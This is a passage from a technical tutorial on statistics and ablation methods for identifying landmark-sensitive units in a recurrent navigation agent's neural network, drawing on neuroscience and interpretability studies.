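| The active region moves | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.80 | 0.80, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0 | −0.33 | 49 |
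| Almost nothing, apart from noise | 0.50, 0.51, 0.50, 0.51 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.51, 0.51 | 0 | 0 | 42 |

The unit in the top row has the same means as the unit with a d-prime of 1.2, but its landmark score is zero. The landmark score could therefore miss a unit that switched on when the agent saw the pink wall and stayed on wherever the agent went next. The unit whose active region moves has no difference in means but a very high landmark score.

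The bottom row is more worrying because standardising stretches a fluctuation of 0.01 to the same size as a real response, so a unit that barely responds can score higher than one that responds strongly in one region. Standardising both maps with a shared mean and standard deviation recovers the uniform shift in the top row, raising its score from 0 to about 39. This does not help with the bottom row, where the remedy is to leave out units whose raw activation barely varies.

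The score also weights every grid point equally, however little time the agent spent there. An agent that always takes an open shortcut may never visit the far end of the long route in open episodes, so the open map there will only contain values carried over from the nearest places it visited.

### How the score changed over training

Liu and Borisyuk calculated the landmark score throughout training for agents with each value of $p$. The average score fell at first, particularly in agents trained with $p$ above 0.1, and then recovered. The dip was smaller in agents that met the pink wall more often. However, the dip in agents with $p = 0.2$ was more like the dip in agents with $p$ of 0.5 or 0.8 than in those with $p = 0.1$, even though the $p = 0.2$ agents met the wall almost as often as the $p = 0.1$ agents.

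Agents with a high $p$ learned to use the shortcut sooner, and their landmark scores later overtook those of the agents that had seen more of the wall. By the end of training, agents that took nearly every open shortcut had average scores above 20, whatever their value of $p$. Liu and Borisyuk conclude that frequent exposure to a landmark helps a network represent it, but that using the landmark in a navigation strategy helps more.

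They suggest that the early dip occurs because the networks first learn to represent location at the expense of other information. The dip coincides with a rapid improvement in the units' spatial maps. They measured this improvement by averaging the standard deviation within every 5-by-5 window of a map, so a speckled map had a higher value than a smooth one. The average dropped sharply as the agents learned to navigate, then levelled off.

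Given the same observation, the dip could also be due to the maps becoming less noisy. Noisy maps correlate poorly with each other, so early in training a unit's open and closed maps could differ because of noise alone. As the maps became smoother, the correlation would rise and the landmark score would fall, even if the unit's response to the wall had not changed. But noise doesn't easily explain why the dip was smaller at low $p$, since the spatial maps improved in much the same way at every value of $p$. Both explanations may be partly right. Comparing maps from two sets of closed episodes would show how much of the score could be due to noise.

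The later rise does not show that the policy uses the high-scoring units, because the agents' routes also changed. Once an agent takes the shortcut, its headings at a given place differ between open and closed episodes, so a unit tuned to heading would have different maps even if it did not respond to the wall. A change of route also explains the high averages more easily than a few units specialised for the wall would, because a layer whose average is above the cut-off probably has a large share of units that pass.

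The critic may also account for part of the rise. The state of the passage affects the return only once an agent uses the shortcut, so scores in the shared layer could increase at that point even for units that the actor doesn't use.

Liu and Borisyuk looked for evidence that the high-scoring units were special. They compared the layer's activity on the two routes, using only open episodes, and found that units with landmark scores above 20 contributed more to the separation between the routes than the other units did. This result also concerns what the units respond to, so it doesn't show whether they affect behaviour. They suggest that the score may simply pick out informative units, since some units in a network tend to become less informative during reinforcement learning.

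### Matching activity to a template of cue positions

The shortcut maze has only one pink section, but if the same cue appears in several places, the investigator can test whether a unit responds at all of them. Kinkhabwala, Gu and colleagues (2020) built a score on this principle in *Visual cue-related activity of cells in the medial entorhinal cortex during navigation*. The medial entorhinal cortex, a region next to the hippocampus, contains grid cells, which fire at points that form a regular triangular lattice across the animal's surroundings.

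Their mice ran along virtual tracks 8 metres long, past pairs of identical towers at uneven intervals. For each cell, the experimenters calculated the average firing rate in every 5-centimetre bin of the track. They also made a template with the value 1 in bins between the front and back edges of a tower and 0 elsewhere. They then slid the template along the firing rates by up to 300 centimetres in either direction and chose the peak in the correlation that was closest to no shift at all. With the template in that position, they calculated a separate correlation around each tower, in a window that included the tower and half its width on either side. The cue score is the mean over the $K$ towers:

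$$\text{cue score} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k(s^*)$$

where $s^*$ is the chosen shift and $r_k$ is the correlation in the window around tower $k$.

Suppose a window has four bins and the tower covers the middle two. If a cell fires at 2, 8, 10 and 4 spikes per second in these bins, its local correlation is 0.95. If it fires at 3, 3, 4 and 4 at the next tower, the correlation there is 0 and the mean over the two towers is 0.47. A cell can therefore score highly only if it responds consistently to most towers. As with the standardised maps, the size of the response does not affect the score, so rates of 0.2, 0.8, 1.0 and 0.4 would also give 0.95.

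The score allows for a shift because many cells fired a little before or after the towers. When Kinkhabwala and colleagues ordered the cells by their shifts, they found a sequence of activity that repeated at each tower. A template fixed to the towers' exact positions would have missed the cells at either end of the sequence. Searching for the best shift also raises the scores of unrelated cells, so the threshold has to come from data put through the same search. The experimenters set it at the 95th percentile of scores obtained with the towers at random positions. About 13 per cent of 789 recorded units passed, compared with the 5 per cent expected by chance.

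To check that the towers were driving the activity, they then used a second version of the track, with the last three towers removed but the water rewards in the same places. The 65 cue cells in this test fired much as before along the first part of the track, where the towers remained, but the clusters of firing at the missing towers' positions disappeared. Since the rewards had not moved, the cells can't have been responding to places where the mouse expected water.

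The method needs unevenly spaced towers because, with regular spacing, a cell that responds to the cues can look the same as a cell with its own regular rhythm. Casali, Shipley and colleagues (2019), in *Entorhinal Neurons Exhibit Cue Locking in Rodent VR*, recorded from the same brain region as mice ran along virtual tracks with repeated cues at regular intervals. They found cells that fired at several evenly spaced points, as grid cells do on a real track, but many of these cells did not have a grid pattern when the mice explored an open arena. Uneven spacing makes it less likely that the two kinds of cell will be confused, but it does not eliminate the problem, and 28 per cent of Kinkhabwala and colleagues' cue cells also passed their test for grid cells.

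A template must also separate cues that a unit may respond to differently. On other tracks, which had different cues on the left and right, Kinkhabwala and colleagues used a separate template for each side and found that most cue cells responded to the cues on only one side. A single template for both sides would have included many cues that such a cell did not respond to, which would have lowered the cell's average score.

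An investigator could apply the cue score to the maze agent by moving the pink patch to several unevenly spaced positions along the long wall while the passage stays closed. The log records when a sight line meets pink, so the template can run over time steps instead of positions, with a value of 1 at each step when pink is in view. The shift then becomes a delay, and a unit that responds two steps after the patch appears will match the template at a delay of two. Units in artificial networks are about as likely to signal with low activations as with high ones, so the investigator should also calculate the score with the activations multiplied by −1.

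### Choosing a score

The best score depends on the cue's form. In the table, "location-bound" means that the response occurs only in part of the arena.

| Type of cue or response | Example in the shortcut maze | Suitable score | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| On or off | The pink section is present or absent | Area under the ROC curve, with the difference of means to show the size of the response | No score for a unit that rises in some episodes and falls equally in others |
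| Graded, with a steady rise or fall | Distance to the wall section | Correlation coefficient | Can be near zero if the unit prefers a middle value |
| Graded, with any other pattern | Heading, or a preferred distance | Mutual information | Too high when episodes are few |
| Remembered | The section was in view some steps ago | Area under the ROC curve, calculated separately for each number of steps since the section left view | The agent's route may differ by then as well |
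| Location-bound, with the cue at one site | The unit responds to the wall only near the corridor entrance | Difference between activity maps, standardised together | Unreliable where the agent seldom goes |
| Location-bound, with the cue at several sites | The pink patch appears at different points along the long wall | Cue score | Needs unevenly spaced sites and ignores the size of the response |

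## Checking that a high score is not an artefact

### Luck among 64 units

If the activity of all 64 units in the maze agent's recurrent layer were unrelated to the pink wall, testing each unit at the 5 per cent level would still pick out 3.2 of them on average. The chance of at least one false positive would be about 96 per cent if the units were independent. Testing every unit at all 36 checkpoints would produce about 115 false positives.

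To see how high scores can get by luck, the investigator permutes the cue labels. Liu and Borisyuk ran each starting position once with the passage open and once with it closed, so the natural method is to toss a coin for each position and, on heads, swap the labels of its two episodes. The investigator recalculates the unit's score from the relabelled episodes and repeats the procedure $B$ times. If $k$ of the relabelled scores are at least as large as the true one in absolute value, then

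$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}.$$

One can also shuffle the labels across all 100 episodes, but this does not account for how similar two episodes with the same start are, and it usually sets the threshold higher than necessary.

Permutation works with any score, but it is most important for the landmark score. Liu and Borisyuk chose their cut-off of 20 by eye, and noisy, unrelated maps score about twice that. Relabelling would leave a noisy unit's maps just as noisy and their scores just as high, so the unit's true score would not stand out from the permuted scores.

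The threshold must also allow for the number of tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by that number, which gives 0.05/64, or about 0.0008. Reaching this level requires at least 1,279 relabellings. With 50 episodes per condition, the d-prime of a unit unrelated to the cue has a standard error of about 0.2, so the threshold is about 0.39 for a single test and 0.67 after the correction. The example unit's d-prime of 1.2 exceeds both.

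Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false positive, which is stricter than necessary for choosing a group of units to silence. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected proportion of false positives among the units that pass. The investigator sorts the 64 p-values from smallest to largest, finds the highest rank $k$ at which the p-value is no more than $0.05k/64$, and accepts the first $k$ units.

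### Signals that change slowly

Permuting single time steps instead of whole episodes gives thresholds that are far too low. Suppose a unit's activations at neighbouring steps have a correlation $\rho$ of 0.9, which fades steadily with distance, while the cue stays the same throughout an episode of 100 steps. The episode's average is then only about as precise as an average of

$$n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho} = 100 \times \frac{0.1}{1.9} \approx 5.3$$

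independent steps. Shuffling destroys the correlation between neighbours, so the null distribution is too narrow by a factor of about 4.4.

Two unrelated signals that both change slowly often appear related, which the statistician Udny Yule called a nonsense correlation in 1926. Meijer (2021) demonstrated the problem in *Neurons in the mouse brain correlate with cryptocurrency price* by comparing the firing rate of each of 40,010 neurons from 58 mice with the price of Bitcoin or Ethereum at the time of the recording.

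| Test | Neurons that passed |
|---|---|
| Standard correlation test (Bitcoin) | 70.5% |
| The same, with Bonferroni correction | 34.7% |
| Comparison with prices shuffled in time | 41.5% |
| Comparison with unbroken stretches of price data from other dates | 5.6% |
| Comparison with prices shifted within the session | 4.2% |

Correcting for multiple tests did not solve the problem, because the individual p-values were already wrong. Once Meijer had valid p-values from the last two methods, correcting for the false discovery rate removed almost every remaining neuron.

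The same error may have affected serious findings. In *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018) re-examined reports of neurons that represent the reward an animal expects from a particular action. They simulated neurons whose firing rates drifted at random, and the usual regression classified 42 per cent of them as action-value neurons, compared with about 10 per cent expected by chance. Doubling the number of blocks of trials did not solve the problem. They then reanalysed real recordings from the basal ganglia and compared each neuron's correlation with action values from its own session to its correlations with action values from other sessions. The proportion classified as action-value neurons fell from 32 to 3.6 per cent.

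Some of that fall could reflect lost sensitivity, since the stricter test also found fewer of the genuine action-value neurons in a simulation (29 per cent, against 42 per cent with the usual regression). *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* defends the claim that such neurons exist, and it first measured the false positive rates of its tests on simulated neurons with realistic correlations over time. Researchers studying artificial networks can do the same by adding simulated, unrelated units to the 64 real ones and counting how many of the simulated units pass.

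Drift is easier to prevent in an artificial agent than in a mouse. If the agent's weights are frozen and its memory is emptied before each episode, nothing drifts from one episode to the next. Slow changes within an episode do not invalidate the permutation test if the investigator keeps each episode whole and permutes only the episode labels.

If a cue changes within an episode, such as whether pink is in view, the investigator can pair the activations from one episode with the cue log from another. *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience* (Harris, 2020) found this session permutation method reliable in simulations. The method needs at least five sessions (here, episodes), because five can be arranged in 120 ways and four in only 24. The sessions must also be the same length, so *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice* cut its sessions to match the shortest.

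Another reliable method is to redraw the cue by the rule that generated it, if that rule is known. In the maze, the environment opens the passage at random, so the investigator can redraw the openings. But whether pink is in view also depends on where the agent has turned, and a randomly drawn sequence of views would not match its movements. Harris and Miller (2023) describe a more elaborate method, conditional randomisation, for experiments in which the stimuli depend on the subject's earlier actions.

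### Circular and linear shifts

If an investigator has only one long run, in which the pink patch appears and disappears many times, there are no other episodes to swap in. The usual approach is then to shift the activations in time relative to the cue log and compare the score at the true alignment with the scores at the shifted ones.

In a circular shift, activations pushed off the end of the recording reappear at the beginning. This uses all the data but joins the last activation to the first. If the unit has drifted during the recording, the join creates a jump that the real recording doesn't contain, and the shifted activations may fit the cue worse for that reason alone. In Harris's simulations, circular shifts produced far more false positives than the linear shifts described below.

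However, Liang, Dyson and colleagues (2025) prove in *False positive control in time series coincidence detection* that circular shifts keep the false positive rate close to its intended level under three conditions. Both signals must be stationary, meaning that their statistics don't depend on absolute time. Each signal's dependence on its past must fade quickly relative to the length of the recording. Changing a short stretch of data must also barely affect the score. Harris's simulated neurons changed their firing level only about twice in 200 trials, so their dependence on the past lasted for much of the recording. A unit that responds to each view of the wall for a few steps, in a run of several thousand, comes much closer to meeting the conditions.

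A linear shift avoids the join by discarding data at both ends. *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series* (Harris, 2020) compares the central part of one signal with stretches of the other that start up to $N$ steps earlier or later. If one signal is stationary and the true alignment scores higher than every shifted one, the p-value is at most $1/(N+1)$, so shifts of up to 19 steps in each direction are enough for a single test at the 5 per cent level. With a Bonferroni correction for 64 units, $N$ would have to be 1,279, which requires a run of more than 2,558 steps. A maze episode has at most 200 steps, and it isn't stationary, since it begins with an empty memory and often ends at the goal.

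Slow change can also produce misleading correlations across training. A landmark score and an agent's rate of shortcut use can both rise over 36 checkpoints without either depending on the other. The checkpoints are not independent observations, so evidence for a link has to come from differences between separately trained agents.

### Position, heading and the coming turn

To separate the effect of the cue from that of the agent's movements, which also differ between open and closed episodes, the investigator can regress the unit's activation on cue, position, heading and action together:

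$$a_t = \beta_0 + \beta_C C_t + \sum_j \beta_j P_{jt} + \beta_1 \sin\theta_t + \beta_2 \cos\theta_t + \sum_k \gamma_k A_{kt} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $a_t$ is the unit's activation, and $C_t$ is 1 if the passage is closed and 0 if it is open. $P_{jt}$ is 1 if the agent is in region $j$ of the arena, which the investigator could divide into 36 squares of 50 by 50 units. $\theta_t$ is the agent's heading, and $A_{kt}$ is 1 if the agent takes action $k$. One region and one action serve as the baseline, so they have no terms. The investigator also adds terms for the actions at the next few steps to account for the coming turn. $\varepsilon_t$ is the part of the activation that the other terms don't explain.

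The investigator fits this model, then fits it again without the cue. The explained variance, $R^2$, is the proportion of the variation in activation that a model accounts for, and the drop between the two fits is the variance that only the cue explains:

$$\Delta R^2 = R^2_{\text{full}} - R^2_{\text{without cue}}$$

A hypothetical unit has a d-prime of 1.2, calculated this time over the same steps as the regression, half of which come from closed episodes.

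| Variables in the model | Explained variance |
|---|---|
| Cue | 0.26 |
| Position, heading and action | 0.40 |
| Cue, position, heading and action | 0.42 |

As the only predictor, the cue explains about 0.26 of the variance in the unit's activity, which follows from d-prime because $d'^2/(d'^2+4) = 1.44/5.44 \approx 0.26$. Removing the cue from the full model lowers the explained variance only from 0.42 to 0.40, so 0.02 is unique to the cue and the other 0.24 is shared with the agent's movements. The shared part could come from a unit that responds to the wall or from one that responds to the route the agent takes because of the wall.

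A small drop is therefore weak evidence that a unit is not cue-sensitive. If an agent always takes an open shortcut, its position and heading soon indicate whether the passage is open, so even a unit that responds only to the colour would add little to the fit.

Describing the agent's movements too crudely can make a unit seem more sensitive to the cue than it is. Suppose a unit is active only near the entrance to the long route, which the agent visits mostly in closed episodes. If the regression includes position only as a straight-line trend across the arena, it can't capture activity confined to this small region and will attribute some of it to the cue. Adding variables also automatically raises $R^2$ on the data used for fitting, so the investigator should calculate it on episodes left out of the fit.

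Classifying units by which coefficients are significant is also risky. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated a learner that never calculated action values, with neurons that encoded the probability of choosing an action. Because choice and value were correlated, 38 per cent of these neurons had a significant coefficient for exactly one action value and would have been classified as representing it. Likewise, a unit may still respond to heading when its coefficient for the wall is significant and its coefficient for heading is not.

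Testing whether the 0.02 could be due to chance is harder than testing the original score. Swapping the labels would break the link between cue and position as well as any link between cue and unit. Harris points out that neither redrawing the cue nor permuting sessions is valid for this kind of question.

Replaying a prescribed trajectory avoids this difficulty. When the agent is moved along the same long route with and without the wall, its movements are identical in both conditions, so swapping labels within each pair is valid again. If the unit's d-prime falls from 1.2 to 0.2 in the replay, the route probably accounted for most of the original difference.

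### Choosing units and measuring them

An investigator who picks the highest-scoring units and reports the same scores used to pick them will overstate their sensitivity. Suppose none of the 64 units responds to the wall and the investigator scores them on 25 episodes per condition. The standard error of d-prime is about 0.28, and the top five units will have an average absolute d-prime of about 0.6. If the investigator measures those five units again on new episodes, keeping each unit's sign from the first set, their average d-prime will be close to zero.

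*Voodoo Neuroscience Revisited* (Neuroskeptic, 2012) lists names for this mistake, including circular analysis, non-independence and double-dipping. The post describes the stir in brain imaging when a draft paper claimed to find the mistake in half of the published work in one field.

The remedy is to choose units on one half of the episodes and report their scores on the other. In the maze, both episodes from a given starting position should go into the same half, because they are identical until the wall section comes into view. That leaves 25 starting positions for selection and 25 for measurement. Choosing which score to use is also a form of selection. Harris argues, for the shift test, that data used to choose a measure should not also be used to test its significance. Someone who tries d-prime, the landmark score and mutual information, and keeps whichever gives the most striking result,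 needs new episodes to calculate the final value.

Randomly assigning single time steps to training and test sets does not work, because the steps on either side of a test step are almost copies of it. In Harris's simulations, models tested on randomly chosen time points predicted an unrelated variable better than chance every time. Holding out unbroken blocks of time from the same session still gave false positives in 54 per cent of simulations for a variable that switched between two states, and in 92 per cent for one that varied continuously.

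Liu and Borisyuk's comparison of landmark-sensitive units with other units has a milder form of the problem, because the same open episodes influenced both the choice of units and the measure of how well they separated the two routes. Choosing the units using some starting positions and measuring the separation on the others would show whether the difference remains.

### Networks with random weights

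Some cue sensitivity exists before any learning. When a sight line meets pink instead of white, two of its three inputs change, and random weights pass that change on to the next layer. If the same actions are replayed in both conditions, nearly every unit in a fully connected layer will respond at least slightly differently. Even vision networks with random weights can contain units that resemble place cells.

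To find out how much training contributed, an investigator can build perhaps 20 untrained copies of the network, each with different random starting weights, and calculate the same scores for them. The copies should receive the observations recorded from the trained agent, because an untrained agent wanders and may seldom see the wall section. If 30 of the trained agent's 64 units pass the cut-off, and 22 pass in a typical random network, training accounts for far fewer than 30 cue-sensitive units.

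An early checkpoint is not a substitute for an untrained network, because the agent may already have begun to learn, as it had by Liu and Borisyuk's first checkpoint. Training may also make the weights larger, which can strengthen responses however the weights are arranged. Shuffling the trained weights within each layer provides a second baseline with weights of the same size.

The baseline matters most for responses to what the agent can see now. In a GRU with small random weights, the gates tend to stay about half open, so a unit keeps roughly half of its previous activation at each step. After ten steps, about a thousandth of the original activation remains, apart from anything that other units feed back. A strong response ten steps after the wall has left view is therefore more likely to come from training.

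A unit that responds to the wall in a random network is still tuned to it, and later layers can learn to use that response. If a unit's score in the trained network matches the random-network baseline, we can conclude only that training is not needed to explain the score.

### Other training seeds

A training seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, including the starting weights. Units with the same number in networks trained from different seeds don't correspond to each other, because the numbering is arbitrary. Swapping units 17 and 40 in one network, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, would leave its outputs unchanged. An investigator who finds that unit 17 follows the wall in one agent therefore learns nothing about unit 17 in another.

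Investigators can instead compare how many units pass in each agent and how the scores are distributed. They can also group units by what they respond to. Liu and Borisyuk pooled the activity maps of units from all their agents, sorted them into clusters, and tracked each cluster's share of units over training. The share tuned to the goal's corner fell, while the share tuned to the entrance of the long route rose.

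Units in the same network learn together, so each agent counts as one independent observation. Suppose five agents trained with $p = 0.1$ have 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9 cue-sensitive units, and five trained with $p = 0.8$ have 10, 12, 13, 15 and 18. There are 252 ways to divide ten agents into two groups of five, and only two of them put the five lowest counts in one group and the five highest in the other, so the p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008. Treating all 640 units as independent would greatly overstate the evidence from ten training runs.

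### What to report

A report of cue-sensitive units should state:

- the layer, the number of units recorded and any units left out because they barely varied
- the number of agents, and of episodes per agent in each condition
- whether one observation was a time step or a whole episode
- the score, its cut-off and whether the investigator fixed both before seeing the results
- what the investigator permuted or shifted, how many times, and the correction for multiple tests
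- the variance that only the cue explains, with the other variables in the regression and how they were coded
- scores from episodes that played no part in choosing the units
- the same scores for networks with random weights, given the same observations
- the number of units that passed in each agent, including agents with none

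## Silencing a unit and measuring the change in behaviour

A unit that passes these checks is probably tuned to the pink wall. To test whether the agent's behaviour depends on the unit, the investigator ablates it by replacing its activation with a value that carries no information about the current situation. They leave the rest of the network alone and check whether the agent's behaviour changes. The result can depend heavily on the replacement value, where in the network they insert it, and which behaviour they measure.

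### Choosing the replacement value

The simplest way to silence a unit is to clamp its output to zero. Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020) did this to groups of units in *How Do You Act?*, an early ablation study of reinforcement-learning agents trained to swing up and balance poles.

However, zero can be a meaningful activation. Suppose a unit in the maze agent has an activation of 0.8 when the pink wall is present and 0 when it is absent. Setting the unit to zero gives the later layers the value they normally get from it when the wall is absent. In closed episodes, the agent might then head for the pink section as if it were a gap. In open episodes, the unit would have been at zero anyway, so the ablation changes nothing. An investigator who measured only how often the agent took an open shortcut would wrongly conclude that the unit didn't matter.

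*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024), a study of the language model GPT-2 small, distinguishes two ways that replacing a unit's value can harm the network's performance. Deletion removes information that later layers need, and only this part of the harm shows how much the network needs the unit. Spoofing inserts false information, so that the network treats the input as a different one or receives a contradictory mixture that did not occur in training.

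There are three common alternatives to zero. Mean ablation uses the unit's average activation. Resample ablation uses its activation from another, randomly chosen input. Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which uses whichever constant leaves the network's output closest to normal. To compare them, we can measure how far the ablated policy $q$ is from the intact policy $p$ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

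$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_a p(a)\,\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)},$$

which is measured in nats. It is zero if the action probabilities have not changed, and it is large if the ablated policy gives a low probability to an action that the intact policy nearly always takes. The table applies each method to unit A in the corridor of doors, which is 1 when the lamp is on and 0 when it is off. Half the doors are locked.

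| Replacement for A | Turns back at a locked door | Turns back at an unlocked door | Average divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 12% | 0 |
| 0 | 12% | 12% | 0.76 |
| 1 | 88% | 88% | 0.76 |
| 0.5, the mean | 50% | 50% | 0.33 |
| A's value at a random door | 88% or 12%, equally often | 88% or 12%, equally often | 0.76 |

In this example 0.5 is also the optimal constant, so deletion accounts for 0.33 nats and spoofing accounts for the other 0.43 nats in the remaining rows. The probability of turning back changes by 38 percentage points on average under every method. Setting the unit to zero, one or a resampled value produces extra divergence because it makes the agent confidently wrong at some doors, while setting it to the mean makes the agent unsure at all of them.

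In GPT-2 small, spoofing accounted for most of the measured damage. Li and Janson ablated attention heads and feed-forward blocks, the main components of a language model, on a task of completing a sentence with the right name. For the median component, replacing it with the optimal constant did 11 per cent as much damage as replacing it with zero, 18 per cent as much as resampling and 33 per cent as much as using the mean. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) also found zeroing too aggressive. Zeroing a component that is irrelevant to the task can disturb later components that are relevant, so the experimenters had to keep more of the model to maintain its performance.

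The choice may matter less for comparing groups of components. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, call zero an arbitrary value, but their conclusions about five language models held when they repeated their experiments with mean ablation. Across pairs of tasks, the falls in accuracy under the two methods correlated at 0.97 for groups of attention heads and feed-forward blocks, and at 0.80 to 0.86 for groups of individual neurons. Falls that correlate highly can still differ in size, so these results are compatible with Li and Janson's. Neither study tested recurrent agents. For a single unit in the maze agent, relying on zero alone would be unwise.

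The mean depends on which episodes are averaged. For the unit that is 0.8 with the wall and 0 without it, equal numbers of open and closed episodes give a mean of 0.4. At the training frequency of an agent with $p = 0.1$, the mean is 0.72, which is close to the unit's normal value with the wall present, so equal numbers are the better choice.

For resample ablation, the investigator should copy an unbroken run of activations from another episode, because drawing a new value at every step would make a slowly changing unit jump abruptly. The optimal constant for one unit is easy to find because GRU activations lie between −1 and 1. The investigator can try 41 evenly spaced values in that range on stored observations and keep the one with the lowest average divergence. The investigator should choose the constant using one set of episodes and measure its effect on another.

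All these methods remove everything the unit conveys. If the unit responds to the agent's position as well as to the wall, the agent may get lost because it lacks position information. A more selective method replaces the activation with the unit's average at the agent's current location, taken over open and closed episodes. This removes most of the information about the wall and keeps most of the information about position. Li and Janson call this kind of method a partial ablation because the replacement still depends on the input.

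### Combinations that never occur naturally

A replacement value can be normal for the unit and still put the layer in an abnormal state. Suppose two units are always either both at 0.8 or both at 0. Setting one to 0 while the other stays at 0.8 creates a combination that the later layers have never received.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that this problem is hard to avoid. In their simplest case, the natural states of two units fill a disc of radius $r$. Combining the first unit's value from the state $(r, 0)$ with the second's from $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the centre and so outside the disc. Enough such replacements will eventually produce a state outside the natural range, unless that range is a box aligned with the units' axes. Such a state is harmless if the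 departure doesn't affect later layers, but misleading if it activates a pathway that the network doesn't otherwise use, because the change in behaviour then reveals little about how the intact network works.

How often this happens is uncertain. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested methods that steer a language model towards a chosen answer by altering its activations. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of the successful interventions depended on later units being outside their usual range. In a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30 per cent for one type of intervention on one task. When Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways in the models, the distance of the altered activations from natural ones poorly predicted which interventions had used those pathways. Checking whether later units were within their natural range worked much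 better, except when each unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

The same check is easy to run in the maze agent. After silencing a unit, the investigator can see whether activations on the actor's branch stay within the range recorded from the intact agent. Hawes and Nolan made a similar check in their track-running agent when they held one pattern of joint activity at zero. The pattern accounted for only 4.1 per cent of the variance in the layer, yet the agent's performance without cues fell by 93 per cent. Activity stayed within its normal range, so a general disruption of the network was unlikely to explain the fall. Strengthening all the recurrent weights by a tenth also ruined performance, but it drove activity far outside that range.

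### Where to intervene in a recurrent layer

Write $x_t$ for the output of the layer before the GRU and $h_{t-1}$ for the GRU's own previous activations. The usual form of its update is

$$g_t = \sigma(W_g x_t + U_g h_{t-1} + b_g)$$

$$s_t = \sigma(W_s x_t + U_s h_{t-1} + b_s)$$

$$\tilde h_t = \tanh\!\left(W_h x_t + U_h (s_t \odot h_{t-1}) + b_h\right)$$

$$h_t = (1 - g_t)\odot h_{t-1} + g_t \odot \tilde h_t$$

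The matrices $W$ and $U$ and the vectors $b$ are learned, $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors element by element. The reset gate $s_t$ controls how much the previous activations influence the new candidate values $\tilde h_t$. The update gate $g_t$ sets how far each unit moves from its old value to its candidate. Some software swaps the roles of $g_t$ and $1 - g_t$.

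A unit's activation in $h_t$ feeds into the actor's branch, the critic's branch and the GRU's update at the next step. The investigator can replace it in the input to any of these.

| Where the replacement goes | Effect at the current step | Effect at later steps |
|---|---|---|
| Actor only | Action probabilities change | None, unless the agent acts differently and so sees something different |
| Actor and critic | Action probabilities and the value estimate change | The same as for the actor only |
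| Memory only | None | Any of the 64 units can change, and so can the actions |
| All three | Action probabilities and the value estimate change | Both routes operate |

Hiding the unit from the critic does not change what a trained agent does, but comparing how silencing affects the value estimate and the action probabilities is still informative. If only the value estimate changes, the unit may respond to the wall because this helped the critic during training.

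Whether a unit is silenced in the actor's input or in the memory matters much more. Suppose a unit has no direct effect on the actor but keeps another unit active after the wall has left the agent's view. Silencing it in the actor's input would change nothing, while silencing it in the memory could send the agent the wrong way several steps later. Hawes and Nolan silenced units in two ways in a simpler recurrent network without gates. To measure each unit's effect on where the agent stopped, they zeroed only the signals it sent back into the recurrent layer and left its connections to the output layers intact. In other experiments they zeroed the unit's activation, which removed its signals to both the recurrent layer and the output layers.

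An investigator who replaces a unit's remembered value also has to choose how long the replacement lasts. Suppose the unit's update gate stays at 0.1, and the investigator sets the remembered value to zero once and then lets the network run normally. If the wall is still in view and the candidate value is 0.8, the unit recovers to 0.08 after one step and about 0.52 after ten. If the wall is out of view and the candidate value is 0, the unit stays at zero and the information is lost. A single reset therefore affects a remembered cue much more than a visible one, whereas holding the unit at zero removes the unit's signal for both.

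In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tested for stored plans in an agent that solves Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They zeroed a channel's previous value and let the network recompute its activation from the observation and the other channels, so the channel could still respond to the current board but could not carry a plan from one step to the next. Doing this to 59 channels that seemed to represent future moves lowered the solve rate by 57.6 per cent. The solve rate fell by 10.5 per cent when they did it to the 37 other channels, and by 41.3 per cent for a random 37 of the 59. Because the channels could still respond to the current board, these falls are better evidence about memory than ordinary zero ablation would have given.

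### Fixed-state tests

A fixed-state test measures a unit's immediate effect on the policy. The investigator takes an observation and the incoming memory from the log, runs the network for one step with the unit intact and again with it silenced, and compares the action probabilities. Since the inputs are the same, any difference is due to silencing the unit.

Suppose the maze agent is just below an open shortcut and facing it. The table shows its action probabilities.

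| | Forward | Turn left | Turn right | Stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Unit silenced | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The divergence is

$$0.80\ln\frac{0.80}{0.40} + 0.10\ln\frac{0.10}{0.45} + 0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.10} + 0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.05} \approx 0.37 \text{ nats}.$$

The order of the two policies matters, since swapping them gives about 0.47 nats, so researchers should state which one they put first. The divergence also does not show which action became more likely. Here, the agent was eight times as likely to go forward as to turn left before the unit was silenced, and is now slightly more likely to turn left. If it always takes the most probable action, it now turns left instead of going forward, but if it samples from the probabilities, it still goes forward 40 per cent of the time.

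Measuring at one junction is not enough, but averaging over every step of an episode can hide a real effect. If silencing the unit produces a divergence of 0.37 at one step and none at the other 39, the average is about 0.009. It is better to average over the steps where the wall should affect the agent's choice, such as those between when it first sees the section and when it commits to a route, and to choose these steps before looking at the results.

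A one-step test misses effects that build up through memory. To measure these, the investigator can replay a whole recorded sequence of observations with the unit removed from memory throughout, and compare the action probabilities at every step. Hawes and Nolan did this with precomputed inputs from a journey at constant speed. For each silenced unit, they recorded how far the peak in stopping probability shifted along the track. The fixed inputs kept random variation in speed and behaviour out of the measurement.

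### Rollouts

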